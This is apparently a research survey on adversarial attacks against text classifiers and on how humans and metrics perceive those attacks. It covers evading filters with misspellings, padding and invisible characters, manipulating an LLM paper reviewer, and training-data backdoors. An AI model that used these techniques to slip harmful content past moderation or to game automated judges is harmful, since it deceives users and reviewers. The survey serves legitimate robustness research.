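*From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) defines adversarial attacks as "label-preserving modifications" that fool machines but not humans. Emoti-Attack fits this definition only if people would label a text the same way with or without the emoji.

People take emoji into account when they judge the sentiment of a text. Upadhyay and colleagues asked 100 students to rate neutral text messages followed by face emoji, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The same messages averaged 3.78 with a positive face and 2.15 with a negative one. Zhou and colleagues discuss the tweet "work should be fun today", in which the emoji makes the remark ironic. Removing emoji changed about 18% of GPT-4's sentiment labels and 20% of GPT-3.5's. Zhou and colleagues point out that some of these changes may be correct, because removing an emoji can also change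 the true sentiment.

Zhang's sentiment rule prevents the crudest changes, such as a crying face after a cheerful remark. But emoji that match a text's sentiment can still make that sentiment stronger. In a second experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues, participants rated slightly negative messages much more negatively with a strong negative face than with a mild one. For positive messages with positive faces, the strength of the emoji made little difference.

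#### GoEmotions

The dataset from Demszky and colleagues contains about 58,000 Reddit comments, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. Twelve of the emotions are positive, eleven negative and four ambiguous. A rule that only requires a negative comment to stay negative therefore permits any of the eleven negative labels.

Some of the labels differ mainly in strength. Demszky and colleagues define "annoyance" as mild anger and have a separate label for "anger". Adding a furious face to an annoyed comment keeps the sentiment negative, but a reader could reasonably change the label to "anger". The raters who labelled the comments saw an emoji beside the name of each emotion that had an obvious one, so an emoji in a comment could directly suggest a label to them.

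*On the Use of Emojis to Train Emotion Classifiers* (2019) labels tweets entirely by their emoji. A tweet with an angry emoji scored −5 is labeled "anger", and one with a sad emoji scored −3 is labeled "sadness". If a tweet contains both kinds, the emotion with the larger absolute total determines the label. Adding two of these sad emoji to a tweet with one such angry emoji would therefore change its label from "anger" to "sadness", although all three emoji are negative.

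Zhang's rule may be stricter than it seems. The formulas use the same symbol for the set of sentiment labels and the classifier's set of labels. Read literally, they require the emoji to express the same specific emotion as the text, which would make a changed label much harder to justify. But Zhang describes f_sen as a sentiment analysis model, and such models usually distinguish only positive, negative and sometimes neutral.

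Another problem is that about 17% of the comments in GoEmotions have more than one correct label. For example, raters gave "OMG, yep!!! That is the final answer. Thank you so much!" both "gratitude" and "approval". If added emoji changed a classifier's answer from one of these labels to the other, the attack would meet Zhang's condition for success even though the new answer was also correct. The paper doesn't explain how the experiment dealt with such comments.

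Not every success on GoEmotions can be excused in this way. According to *Emoji as Affective Symbols* (Fischer and Herbert, 2021), many emoji don't stand for one particular emotion and take their meaning from the message around them. Adding a vague smile to "Thank you so much!" leaves it an expression of gratitude, so a classifier that changes its label to "pride" is wrong. With a single candidate, Emoti-Attack changed RoBERTa's label on almost 80% of the comments, and the emoji are unlikely to have changed the meaning of all those comments. However, Zhang prints no examples of altered texts, so readers can't estimate the share of real errors.

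#### Tweet Emoji

Zhang describes the other dataset only as Twitter posts "with associated emoji usage patterns" and names no source. The most likely source is the emoji task in *TweetEval*, a set of tests for tweet classifiers by Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020). *SuperTweetEval* (2023) contains a similar task with a longer list of emoji.

The TweetEval task comes from the 2018 competition, which Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2018) describe in *SemEval 2018 Task 2*. The organisers collected tweets that contained exactly one emoji, which had to be among the 20 most common. They removed the emoji and asked programs to predict it from the words alone. One tweet reads "Last hike in our awesome camping weekend!"

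If this is Zhang's dataset, the attack adds emoji to texts from which the organisers had removed them. Suppose the camper had used a sun, and the attacker puts red hearts at both ends of the tweet. A classifier that then answers "red heart" has named an emoji that is in the tweet. That answer is wrong if the task is to recover the writer's choice, which the attacker can't change, but sensible if the task is to say which emoji suits the altered text. The altered tweet would not have qualified for the dataset, because it contains more than one emoji.

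The labels also overlap in meaning. The competition's programs tended to confuse the camera emoji with the camera-with-flash emoji, and less common hearts with the red one. If added emoji make a classifier switch from one heart to another, the attack counts as a success, but the change hardly matters. An emoji can also be part of what the classifier is supposed to judge, like the comma that turns "No patients complained" into "No, patients complained", but on Tweet Emoji this applies to every altered text.

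### What a fair test would need

Readers would have to relabel the texts without seeing the original labels. They should also label unaltered texts, because people often disagree about emotions. In GoEmotions, three or more raters agreed on a label for only 31% of the comments. Each text would therefore need several readers, and the test would have to compare how often their labels changed with how often they disagreed about the unaltered texts.

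A test also needs a baseline of random emoji that match the sentiment of the text, with the same lengths and the same number of attempts. Without it, we can't tell whether the trained generator contributes anything. Suppose each random matching sequence independently had a 10% chance of changing the label. An attacker with 30 attempts would then succeed on 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96% of texts, the same as Zhang's highest rate against RoBERTa. Repeated attempts on the same text aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be high. The results with one candidate are better evidence for the generator because they don't benefit from repetition.

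Zhang gives no one-candidate results for the five larger models. Tests of these models also need a control for random variation, because many language models choose their words partly at random. Asking for the emotion of an unaltered comment 15 times might produce a different label at least once. Without knowing how often that happens, we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's 75% was due to emoji.

Relabelling would be of little use on Tweet Emoji because people are poor at the task. Barbieri, Ballesteros and Saggion (2017) found in *Are Emojis Predictable?* that their program guessed the missing emoji better than people did. A news-topic dataset such as AG News would be more suitable. A smiling face gives no clue to whether an article is about sport or business, so if adding one changed the classifier's label, the new label would almost certainly be wrong.

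## One group of readers shown both kinds of attack

Most human tests of misspellings and of word substitution have used different readers, texts and questions, so their results don't show which kind of change people notice more easily. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), Tzu-Ling Lin and colleagues showed both kinds to the same 31 graduate students. When asked to find the altered paragraph in a scientific paper, 96% of those who answered found the one with DeepWordBug's misspellings, but only 8% found the one where BERT-Attack had replaced words. The gap was much smaller when the students were asked which of two papers was altered, at 62% and 50%.

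### The papers and the two tasks

The attacks targeted a language model that reviews scientific papers and marks each one from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. An attack succeeded if it raised the total by at least one point. This differs from attacking a classifier because a paper has no correct total, so readers can't confirm that an altered paper keeps its label. The closest equivalent of validity would be that readers give the original and altered versions the same marks, but Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

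They used DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and PuncAttack, their name for the attack by Formento and colleagues that puts punctuation marks inside words. They used TextFooler and BERT-Attack for word substitution. The fifth attack, StyleAdv, rewrites whole sentences in another style, in this case the Bible's.

The students all had a background in deep learning and language processing. In one task, they saw an altered paper next to a clean one, apparently the same paper before the attack, and chose the one that looked manipulated. In the other, they saw one altered paper, learned which attack had been used on it, and marked the paragraph they thought had been changed. They could answer "can't distinguish" in both tasks.

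| Attack | Picked the altered paper | Couldn't distinguish | Found the paragraph | Couldn't distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 62% | 55% | 96% | 14% |
| PuncAttack | 88% | 41% | 69% | 10% |
| TextFooler | 63% | 45% | 26% | 7% |
| BERT-Attack | 50% | 72% | 8% | 10% |
| StyleAdv | 73% | 24% | 21% | 34% |

### How many answers are behind the 50%?

For BERT-Attack, the share of correct answers in the first task and the share of undecided readers add up to 122%, so the accuracy figures must leave out the undecided readers.

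All twenty percentages fit 29 answers per attack. They don't all fit 31, because no whole number out of 31 rounds to PuncAttack's 41%. If 29 is right, 21 readers couldn't tell BERT-Attack's paper from the clean one, and four of the other eight (50%) chose correctly.

| Attack | Right paper, of those who chose | Right paper, of all 29 | Right paragraph, of those who chose | Right paragraph, of all 29 |
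|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 8 of 13 | 28% | 24 of 25 | 83% |
| PuncAttack | 15 of 17 | 52% | 18 of 26 | 62% |
| TextFooler | 10 of 16 | 34% | 7 of 27 | 24% |
| BERT-Attack | 4 of 8 | 14% | 2 of 26 | 7% |
| StyleAdv | 16 of 22 | 55% | 4 of 19 | 14% |

Lin and colleagues call BERT-Attack the stealthiest method because readers did no better than chance. The 21 undecided readers are better evidence for this than the four correct answers out of eight, which are weak evidence because the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

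The results for DeepWordBug and TextFooler are also hard to tell from guessing. If thirteen people guessed, at least eight would be right 29% of the time, and if sixteen guessed, at least ten would be right 23% of the time. Only PuncAttack's 15 of 17 is very unlikely to be luck, though StyleAdv's 16 of 22 is fairly unlikely to be. The first task therefore gives no good reason to rank misspellings above or below TextFooler's synonyms.

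### Why the ranking changes with the task

In the second task, 18 readers answered correctly about PuncAttack, up from 15 in the first. Accuracy still fell from 88% to 69% because more readers gave an answer. Lin and colleagues explain the lower figure by saying that readers sense something is off but can't locate such sparse changes in a long article, though the counts give little reason to think PuncAttack was harder to find in the second task.

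The rise in right answers for DeepWordBug, from 8 to 24, is real. Readers can recognize a misspelling without seeing the original, so those who know what to look for can search the paper until they find it. In the first task, readers didn't know what kind of change to expect and had two long papers to compare. Even those who noticed the misspelling might have thought it was the author's mistake. That is less plausible for PuncAttack, which changed "conjunction" to "c&onjunction" in one of the paper's examples.

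Readers usually have to compare a word with the original to be sure it was replaced. Knowing that the attack swaps words doesn't help much if the new word is common in such papers. TextFooler's replacements were somewhat easier to find than BERT-Attack's, perhaps because they fit the context less well. In the sentence with "conjunction", TextFooler changed "The model can also be used" to "The paragon can also be used", which few researchers would write.

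StyleAdv shows the reverse pattern. Its changes are large, so they are easy to notice beside the original sentence, but the rewritten sentence can look ordinary by itself. The paper's example only adds "a variety of" and "the" and removes a hyphen, and the result does not sound biblical.

The two tasks also have different chance levels. A random guess between two papers is right half the time. If a paper has 40 paragraphs and the attack changed one, a random guess is right 2.5% of the time. TextFooler's 26% in the second task would then be well above chance, although its 63% in the first task might not be.

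Most readers who couldn't find a replaced word still marked a paragraph. For BERT-Attack, 26 of the 29 marked one and 24 were wrong, with an average confidence of 2.86 on a five-point scale. For TextFooler, 20 of 27 were wrong, with an average confidence of 3.17. A moderator told that a text contains swapped words may therefore flag the wrong passage.

Neither task matches ordinary reviewing, where a reviewer has neither the clean copy provided in the first task nor the warning given in the second. The second task also included no unaltered papers, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate. DeepWordBug's 96% shows that people can find misspellings when they look for them, but an unsuspecting reviewer would probably notice fewer and might not find them suspicious.

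### Unnoticed but not valid

The BERT-Attack example uses the same sentence, which says that a model can help with "implicit relation discovery". The attack changed "implicit" to "explicit". The new sentence is grammatical and sounds like something a researcher would write, but it makes a different claim about what the model does.

Lin and colleagues describe BERT-Attack as substituting synonyms that preserve meaning, and conclude that attacks of this kind tend to be stealthier. But their example replaces a word with its antonym, and BERT-Attack doesn't distinguish antonyms from synonyms. The readers' low scores show that the new words were inconspicuous, but an inconspicuous word can still change the meaning.

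The changes in the misspelled and punctuated versions of the sentence are easy to notice, but anyone who reads "c&onjunction" still knows which word the author meant. In this example, the more noticeable changes do less harm to the meaning.

### What the similarity scores reward

Lin and colleagues also measured how much each attack changed the text. They compared only the sentences that differed and divided the number of changed characters by the average length of the two versions. They measured similarity of meaning with BERTScore.

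| Attack | Characters changed | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.9% | 0.9816 |
| PuncAttack | 0.7% | 0.9749 |
| TextFooler | 7.6% | 0.9885 |
| BERT-Attack | 13.6% | 0.9828 |
| StyleAdv | 131% | 0.8558 |

Both word-substitution attacks scored higher than both character-level attacks, even though they changed many times more characters. The gaps are small, but a measure of meaning should rank the character-level attacks higher, since a typo rarely changes what a sentence says.

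BERTScore works token by token. A language model computes a vector for every token in both texts, taking the surrounding words into account. For each token of the original x, the program finds the most similar token in the altered text x′ and averages these similarities. It then does the same in the other direction:

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

P = (1/|x′|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

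Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and, for simplicity, the vectors of unchanged tokens stay the same. If an attack replaces "implicit" with "explicit" and the two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, then P, R and F are all 19.9/20 = 0.995. If the attack misspells a word instead, the tokenizer may split it into three pieces. With a cosine of 0.6 for each piece, R is 19.6/20 = 0.98, P is 20.8/22 ≈ 0.945 and F is about 0.96. The cosines are invented, but they illustrate the two reasons the scores differ. A misspelling produces several poorly matched tokens, while a replacement produces one token that may match well because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts.

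BERTScore is also high for texts about different things. When Lin and colleagues applied it to human-written reviews, pairs of reviews about the same paper averaged 0.840 and pairs about different papers averaged 0.847. A score of 0.98 is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, and this version of the score seems to respond more to shared style than to shared content.

The Universal Sentence Encoder has a similar bias. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it to compare original and altered AG News items in their tests on BERT. The last column shows the similarity lost per edit.

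| Attack | Mean edit distance | Similarity | Similarity lost per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE (words) | 15.07 | 0.97 | 0.002 |
| BERT-Attack (words) | 20.66 | 0.93 | 0.003 |
| TextFooler (words) | 53.18 | 0.84 | 0.003 |
| Charmer (characters) | 3.68 | 0.95 | 0.014 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 11.75 | 0.78 | 0.019 |
| Pruthi and colleagues (characters) | 6.25 | 0.86 | 0.022 |

Each edited character lowered similarity four to eleven times as much in a misspelling attack as in a word-substitution attack. On average, DeepWordBug's texts would fail TextFooler's minimum sentence similarity of 0.878 and BAE's would pass. Readers would probably reject BAE's texts and accept DeepWordBug's. In the survey of 378 people, participants labelled BAE's texts little better than chance, whereas readers in the TextBugger study labelled its mostly misspelled texts almost as well as the originals.

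The comparison with readers is rough, because the survey used short, often heavily altered reviews, whereas BAE changed only a few words in each news item and succeeded on just 17% of them. The encoder has trouble with misspellings, probably because a misspelled word contributes little of its meaning to the sentence vector. The effect is close to deleting the word, and DeepWordBug misspells the words that matter most. A substituted word still contributes a meaning, usually a related one. TextFooler also uses this encoder as a filter, so its texts have already passed the test used to measure them.

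BERTScore and encoder similarity differ even on punctuation. In the tests by Formento and colleagues, apostrophes inside words left the encoder's similarity at 1, while PuncAttack has the lowest BERTScore of the four attacks that change words or characters. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports a more extreme case, an altered text message with a BERTScore of 0.83 and an encoder similarity of 0.29. The paper concludes that neither score reflects the quality of adversarial texts and relies on a language model's ratings instead.

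### When the scores do follow human judgment

The scores are more useful for comparing changes of the same kind, such as the word replacements that Hauser and colleagues had people judge. The encoder also does well on ordinary sentences. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.78 between its scores and human ratings on the STS benchmark, a standard collection of sentence pairs, compared with 0.87 for a version of BERT trained for the task.

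An attack, however, tries many changes and keeps those that fool the classifier and pass the similarity test, so it tends to select pairs whose similarity score is too high. A correlation measured on ordinary sentences is weak evidence of how reliable the score is for those pairs.

In the 2024 InCrediblAE competition, many teams tried to fool classifiers that detect misinformation, some by changing characters and others by replacing words. The automatic score multiplied three numbers between 0 and 1, which measured whether the label changed and how similar the altered text was to the original in meaning and in characters. According to *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), the automatic measures agreed poorly with human judgment, and methods that replaced words often changed the meaning of a whole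 phrase.

In the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, the majority verdict was that 318 of 680 texts kept their meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. No automatic measure could therefore have matched all the annotators closely.

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) compared scores with readers' judgments for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants altered texts in a classifier's training data. Seven native English speakers read a mix of 200 unaltered film-review texts and 200 altered ones, 20 from each of ten attacks, and picked out those that seemed likely to be altered.

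One attack inserts the words "I watch this 3D movie" in the middle of a sentence. It had the highest encoder similarity of the ten attacks (0.82) and the highest ParaScore (0.94), a measure designed for paraphrases. But readers also spotted it most easily, missing only 22% of its texts. Another attack turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there." It had the third-highest encoder similarity, but readers gave its texts the lowest rating for preserving meaning, 2.10 out of 5.

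You and Lowd found no strong correlation between either score and the human ratings. Their published averages give a correlation of −0.34 between encoder similarity and the share of altered texts that readers missed, or about 0.1 without the attack that inserts the film sentence. Readers may therefore notice a change even when the similarity score is high. Ten attacks are too few for a precise estimate, and most of them paraphrase whole sentences, so these figures don't show how well the scores work for synonyms or typos.

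### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask a language model to assess altered texts instead of computing a similarity score, and the results for meaning are fairly good. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with two human annotators on 150 examples. The model agreed with the annotators on whether two texts were equivalent in meaning about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.68 with one annotator and 0.64 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.63.

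*LBA* (2026), which introduces a label-only word-substitution attack, used GPT-4o to check whether altered texts kept their labels. Ten volunteers labelled similar texts. The table shows the share of texts given the original label.

| Attack | MR, GPT-4o | MR, volunteers | IMDB, GPT-4o | IMDB, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
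| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

The figures never differ by more than about four percentage points, which is encouraging. They don't test agreement on individual texts, because the volunteers judged versions from attacks with a larger query budget. More queries generally allowed smaller changes, which may explain why the volunteers' figures are mostly higher on the short MR reviews. According to both judges, about a third of the altered MR reviews no longer have their original label, even for the newest attack.

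Naturalness is harder to check. *LBA* also reports how often GPT-4o "fully understood" a text, and takes this as a sign that the changes are hard to detect. The rate for the texts LBA altered ranged from 16% on AG News to 68% on IMDB. The paper gives no rate for the original texts, and GPT-4o might have trouble with unaltered news items too. The volunteers labelled sentiment but weren't asked whether anything looked altered.

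The most direct test of how well a model judges naturalness used computer code. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that rename variables and functions, for example from "swapBlank" to "swapBlace" or from "copy" to "create". GPT-4 and six programmers rated how natural the new names were on a five-point scale.

| Attack | Same rating | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
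| MHM | 86% | 100% |
| WIR | 82% | 100% |
| Beam-Attack | 57% | 97% |
| ALERT | 49% | 90% |

The high agreement on MHM is weak evidence that GPT-4's ratings are reliable. GPT-4 gave the lowest rating, 1, to between 75% and 97% of MHM's examples, depending on the task and the model under attack, so a rater who always chose 1 would have agreed with it most of the time. Agreement was lowest for ALERT, which chooses names that fit the context, so GPT-4 was least reliable on the attack most designed to look natural.

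GPT-4's instructions also identified the adversarial version. Tonni and colleagues had found that a warning made people more suspicious of unaltered texts as well, and it might affect a model the same way. Mu and colleagues did measure false alarms for a smaller model they trained on GPT-4's ratings. It flagged 4% to 9% of unaltered code when a rating of 2 or less counted as a sign of attack, and 7% to 17% when the limit was 3.

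That smaller model still correlated more strongly with the programmers' ratings (rank correlation 0.67) than the older measures did. A version of BERTScore for code reached 0.48, about the same strength as edit distance (−0.47), and perplexity had almost no relation to the ratings (−0.06). These results are for renamed variables in code and may not apply to prose. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, so a current model might do better.

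There seems to be no comparable test for ordinary text. Na and colleagues had ChatGPT pick the more natural text between Q-faker's and a rival attack's, and it picked Q-faker's in 108 of 166 comparisons. Their human raters compared Q-faker's texts only with the originals, so it is unknown whether people would have made the same choices.

A model used to judge perceptibility could make a mistake with invisible characters that no reader would, because it may treat "doctor" with a zero-width space in it as a damaged word.

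## Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

Many papers on text attacks assume that an attack must go unnoticed. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this necessary and treats similarity limits as an easier substitute for asking people. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject this requirement in security research. Someone sending an abusive message needs to get it past the filter and have the target understand it, and has no reason to hide the changes. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* takes the opposite view, because fake news and phishing have to convince a person as well as evade the classifier. Each position is right about some attacks, depending on what the attacker wants the reader to do.

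### What an attacker may change

The argument that an attack need not go unnoticed goes back to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), who wrote mainly about images in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They sorted attackers by what they are allowed to change and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| Kind of attack | Starting point | What the attacker must achieve | Example |
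|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Fixed | Nobody can tell the result from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Fixed | The content survives | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Free | People take the input for a real one | An advertisement that secretly commands a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Free | The input carries a certain content | Spam |
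| Unconstrained input | Free | Nothing beyond the error | Fooling the face recognition of a stolen phone |

The pirate in the second row has to evade a program that scans for copyrighted video. Cropping the picture may be enough, and viewers will accept the cropping as long as they can follow the fight. Readers of the illegally shared PDF that Morris and colleagues mention are just as tolerant.

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which an altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. A subtle change can help an attacker deny the attack or keep using it longer. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make an obvious one, or start from a different input.

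An attacker's freedom to choose the starting text matters a great deal in text classification. A spammer can write a new message instead of making a small change to a given one, or can alter nothing and wait for the filter to make a mistake. If a filter misses 0.3% of spam, a spammer who sends a million different messages gets about 3,000 through.

### Starting from the attacker's goals

Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning to text. They distinguish four uses of adversarial texts: exposing security problems, evaluating models, explaining models' decisions and providing extra training data. They argue that most papers mix these up. For example, papers claim to reveal a security problem but test sentiment classifiers, which few people have a reason to attack.

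For security research, Chen and colleagues prioritize fooling the classifier, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries. Small changes and good grammar come second. They assume that the attacker has label-only access and knows nothing about language models. They concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally, but claim that an attacker who has to choose will give up quality first.

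They collected ten datasets for five tasks: detecting misinformation, fake reviews, toxic comments, spam and sensitive information. They also built a deliberately crude attack, Rocket, which makes random typing errors and adds many repetitions of a harmless word around the text. They based it partly on real posts from Chinese social media, such as a website advertisement that ends with words about dental health and swollen gums.

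Rocket had the highest success rate against BERT classifiers on four of the ten datasets, BERT-Attack on five and DeepWordBug on one. But BERT-Attack needed 6 to 72 times as many queries as Rocket, and most of its successes were useless to an attacker because the text lost its harmful meaning. For two of the tasks, annotators scored 100 altered texts per attack from 0 (the harmful meaning is gone) to 2 (it is fully preserved). BERT-Attack averaged 0.45 on fake reviews and 0.35 on toxic comments, while Rocket averaged 1.78 and 1.98. This is good evidence that an attack that makes obvious changes can preserve meaning far better than one designed to be subtle.

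The evidence that such attacks work in practice is weaker. No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of the texts in either spam dataset, even though spam seems to suit the argument best. Chen and colleagues also tested only one kind of victim classifier, and the changes were extreme. In the toxic comments task, Rocket added the word "peace" 180 times, although the comments in one of the two datasets averaged 14 words.

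These padded comments scored as more fluent than the originals because their perplexity under a language model was 96% to 98% lower. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the model was trained on a lot of informal writing. A simpler explanation is that the next word is easy to predict after a few dozen repetitions of "peace".

A program could also spot the repetition easily. The defence that Chen and colleagues tested compares word frequencies to find substituted words, and they didn't test one that looks for repetition. An obvious change can therefore put the attacker at a disadvantage even if no person objects to it, because it gives the defender a pattern to search for.

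### Texts that have to convince someone

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, who surveyed 378 readers, point out that fake news "ultimately targets human eyes". They give the example of a fake news item altered to get past a detector. The new version mentioned a "Donald Hobo", and a story about people who don't exist is unlikely to mislead anyone. They conclude that an invalid or unnatural text is not a relevant threat. Tonni and colleagues make a similar point about phishing emails, because security courses teach people to look for errors and clumsy writing.

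Both sides agree that an attack must be valid, but they disagree about naturalness, and here the survey goes too far. Its list of texts meant for human readers also includes hate speech, which doesn't have to deceive its reader. A misspelled insult can still offend someone who knows the misspelling is deliberate. The survey's suspicion rates count against an attack only if the attack fails once the reader becomes suspicious.

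Rusert (2024), in *VertAttack*, argues against requiring attacks to be imperceptible, because many papers don't require it and doing so would exclude nearly all character-level attacks. The first reason is weak, since what researchers usually do is little evidence of what attackers need. Rusert's reader test is more useful. The attack's changes are plainly visible, but crowd workers still labelled 77 of 100 altered film reviews correctly, compared with 81 of the originals. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, likewise found that readers recognised harmful content that automated moderation missed.

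### Disguised words in ordinary comments

People often write visibly altered words online. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 unusual spellings from about 18 million texts, many of them from collections of offensive posts. Their program groups words that sound alike and differ by only a few characters, such as "republican" and "republikan" or "dirty" and "dirrrty".

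They then checked whether the misspellings that attack programs produce also occur in real comments. For five offensive words, they generated every misspelling each attack could make and counted those that at least 50 different people had used on Reddit. They did a similar check for about 3,000 offensive words in 34 million news comments, this time counting any misspelling that appeared at least once.

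| Source of the spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues' collection | 82.4% | 55.7% |
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

The comparison is biased towards the collection, which comes partly from Reddit and news comments. The figures for the other two attacks don't have this bias, and they suggest that people use some of TextBugger's spellings but almost none of DeepWordBug's.

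The counts show that visible disguises are common, but not how many of them are attempts to avoid moderation. "Dirrrty" may be spelled that way for emphasis, and "democRATs", another example, is obviously mockery. Le and colleagues also had no record of which comments had faced a filter.

Le and colleagues want attacks to be inconspicuous because moderators may remove posts that look machine-made. They showed people pairs of altered comments, one with spellings from their collection and one with changes made by TextBugger. People more often judged the comment with the collected spellings to be human-written, and some said they had seen such spellings on Reddit or YouTube. Readers can therefore notice a change and still find it natural if they assume the writer chose it.

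This weakens one of the survey's two reasons for leaving out character-level attacks, that people notice them easily. The other was that a spell checker can reverse them, but in tests on BERT and RoBERTa, adding a spelling corrector lowered the average success rate of Le and colleagues' attack by only 7.5 percentage points, to 73.7%.

### Three kinds of reader

An attacker's needs depend on who reads the text and what that reader is supposed to do. The table applies this to a spam message, a product review and a document that an inspector checks.

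| Text and reader | Validity | Naturalness | Visual identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam advertisement, read by a possible customer | Needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Phishing message, read by its intended victim | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Fake product review, read by a shopper | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Document, read by an inspector without the original | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
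| Document, read by an inspector who compares it with the original | Needed | Needed | Needed |

#### A spam message

An advertisement for cheap pills has to tell the recipient what is for sale and where to buy it. A recipient who wants the pills may not care that the message says "p1lls". Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier research on spammers who deliberately misspelled the words that filters look for. Clumsy writing may put off some customers, but the spammer can make up for that by sending more messages.

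A phishing message that claims to come from a bank has to look genuine, so a spelling like "acc0unt" could make the recipient suspicious. The recipient hasn't seen the original wording, though, so a natural synonym would work as well as an invisible character. Invisible characters are more useful in a web address, where the attacker can't substitute a synonym.

Phishing messages need a different test of validity from film reviews. Readers can say whether a film review is positive, but a phishing message works only if the victim doesn't recognize it as phishing, which is its correct label. The people who judge validity must therefore know the facts and decide whether the message is still a fraud. This problem didn't arise in the survey because all its texts were about sentiment.

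#### A product review

A fake review has to praise the product and convince shoppers that a customer wrote it. If it sounds machine-made, it won't persuade them, even if it keeps the praise and gets past the filter.

Chen and colleagues' results look much less impressive by this standard. Rocket's highest success rate, 97.2%, was on computer-generated product reviews. For reviews, it put the word "up" three times before the text and eight times after it. "The doctor is a joy to watch." would become "up up up The doctor is a joy to watch. up up up up up up up up", possibly with some typing errors. Chen and colleagues chose "up" because they considered it an encouraging word that wouldn't affect whether a review seemed authentic, but they didn't ask any shoppers whether it did.

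A fake review can contain errors without making readers suspicious. Tonni and colleagues compare two altered versions of a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture". One starts with "gaced", which looks like a typing error. The other, produced by TextFooler, starts with "complied with" and calls American teen comedies "usa childish comedies". Both differ visibly from the original, but only the second is likely to make a reader wonder who wrote it.

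#### A document checked by an inspector

Inspectors may judge the content of a text or look for signs of tampering. An invisible change is useless against an inspector who judges the content. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposed attack in which a bank's machine misreads a cheque and pays out too much. A teller who looks at the picture of the cheque sees the true amount, and the bank can reverse the payment. Similarly, a moderator who opens an abusive post with zero-width spaces in it sees an abusive post, so the attack can work only if the classifier never passes the post on to the moderator.

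Going unnoticed helps an attacker when someone inspecting the text can't tell the correct label by reading it. Morris and colleagues mention a plagiarised paper altered to fool a plagiarism checker. A teacher who doesn't know the source can't see that the paper is copied, but may become suspicious if the grammar is strange, so the paper has to seem natural.

The altered text must look identical to the original when the inspector has both and is looking for differences. Suppose an author alters a paper to get a higher mark from a reviewing program, and an editor compares it with the version the author posted online. The editor will find a synonym as easily as a typing error, so only a change that is invisible on screen can pass. If the editor compares the two files by computer, even an invisible change will be found.

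This comes close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find, but the author can easily get around the requirement by posting the altered version online as well. The attack has to go unnoticed only if the attacker has no control over the copy used for comparison.

### Testing a model without an attacker

Researchers also alter texts to test whether a model's label stays the same under changes that shouldn't affect it. These tests aren't meant to deceive anyone, so the changes can be obvious as long as they are valid. Chen and colleagues point out that the researcher can also have full access to the model, since the aim is to improve it.

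The papers disagree about how noticeable these changes can be. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, accepts invalid words and obvious grammatical errors only if the purpose is to make the model more robust. Chen and colleagues take almost the opposite view, that it is important to keep changes small in training data because the examples should be of high quality.

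Small changes are useful here mainly because they save labelling work. Gilmer and colleagues explain that an image very close to a labelled one can be given the same label without anyone looking at it. This is unreliable for text, where a one-letter edit can change the correct label, so researchers who limit the size of the changes still have to check the labels.

Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's altered texts lowered a classifier's accuracy, while training on texts from TFAdjusted, their stricter version of TextFooler, did not. This is probably because more of TextFooler's texts had changed meaning but kept their old label, so the classifier learned from more wrong labels.

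Naturalness matters in a stability test only if the researcher wants to predict how well a model will work for its users. The altered texts should then contain the errors and spellings that those users produce, in roughly the same proportions. Many of these alterations will be easy to notice. Le and colleagues' collection would be a better source for a test of comment moderation than a list of carefully chosen synonyms, because it contains words that people actually typed.
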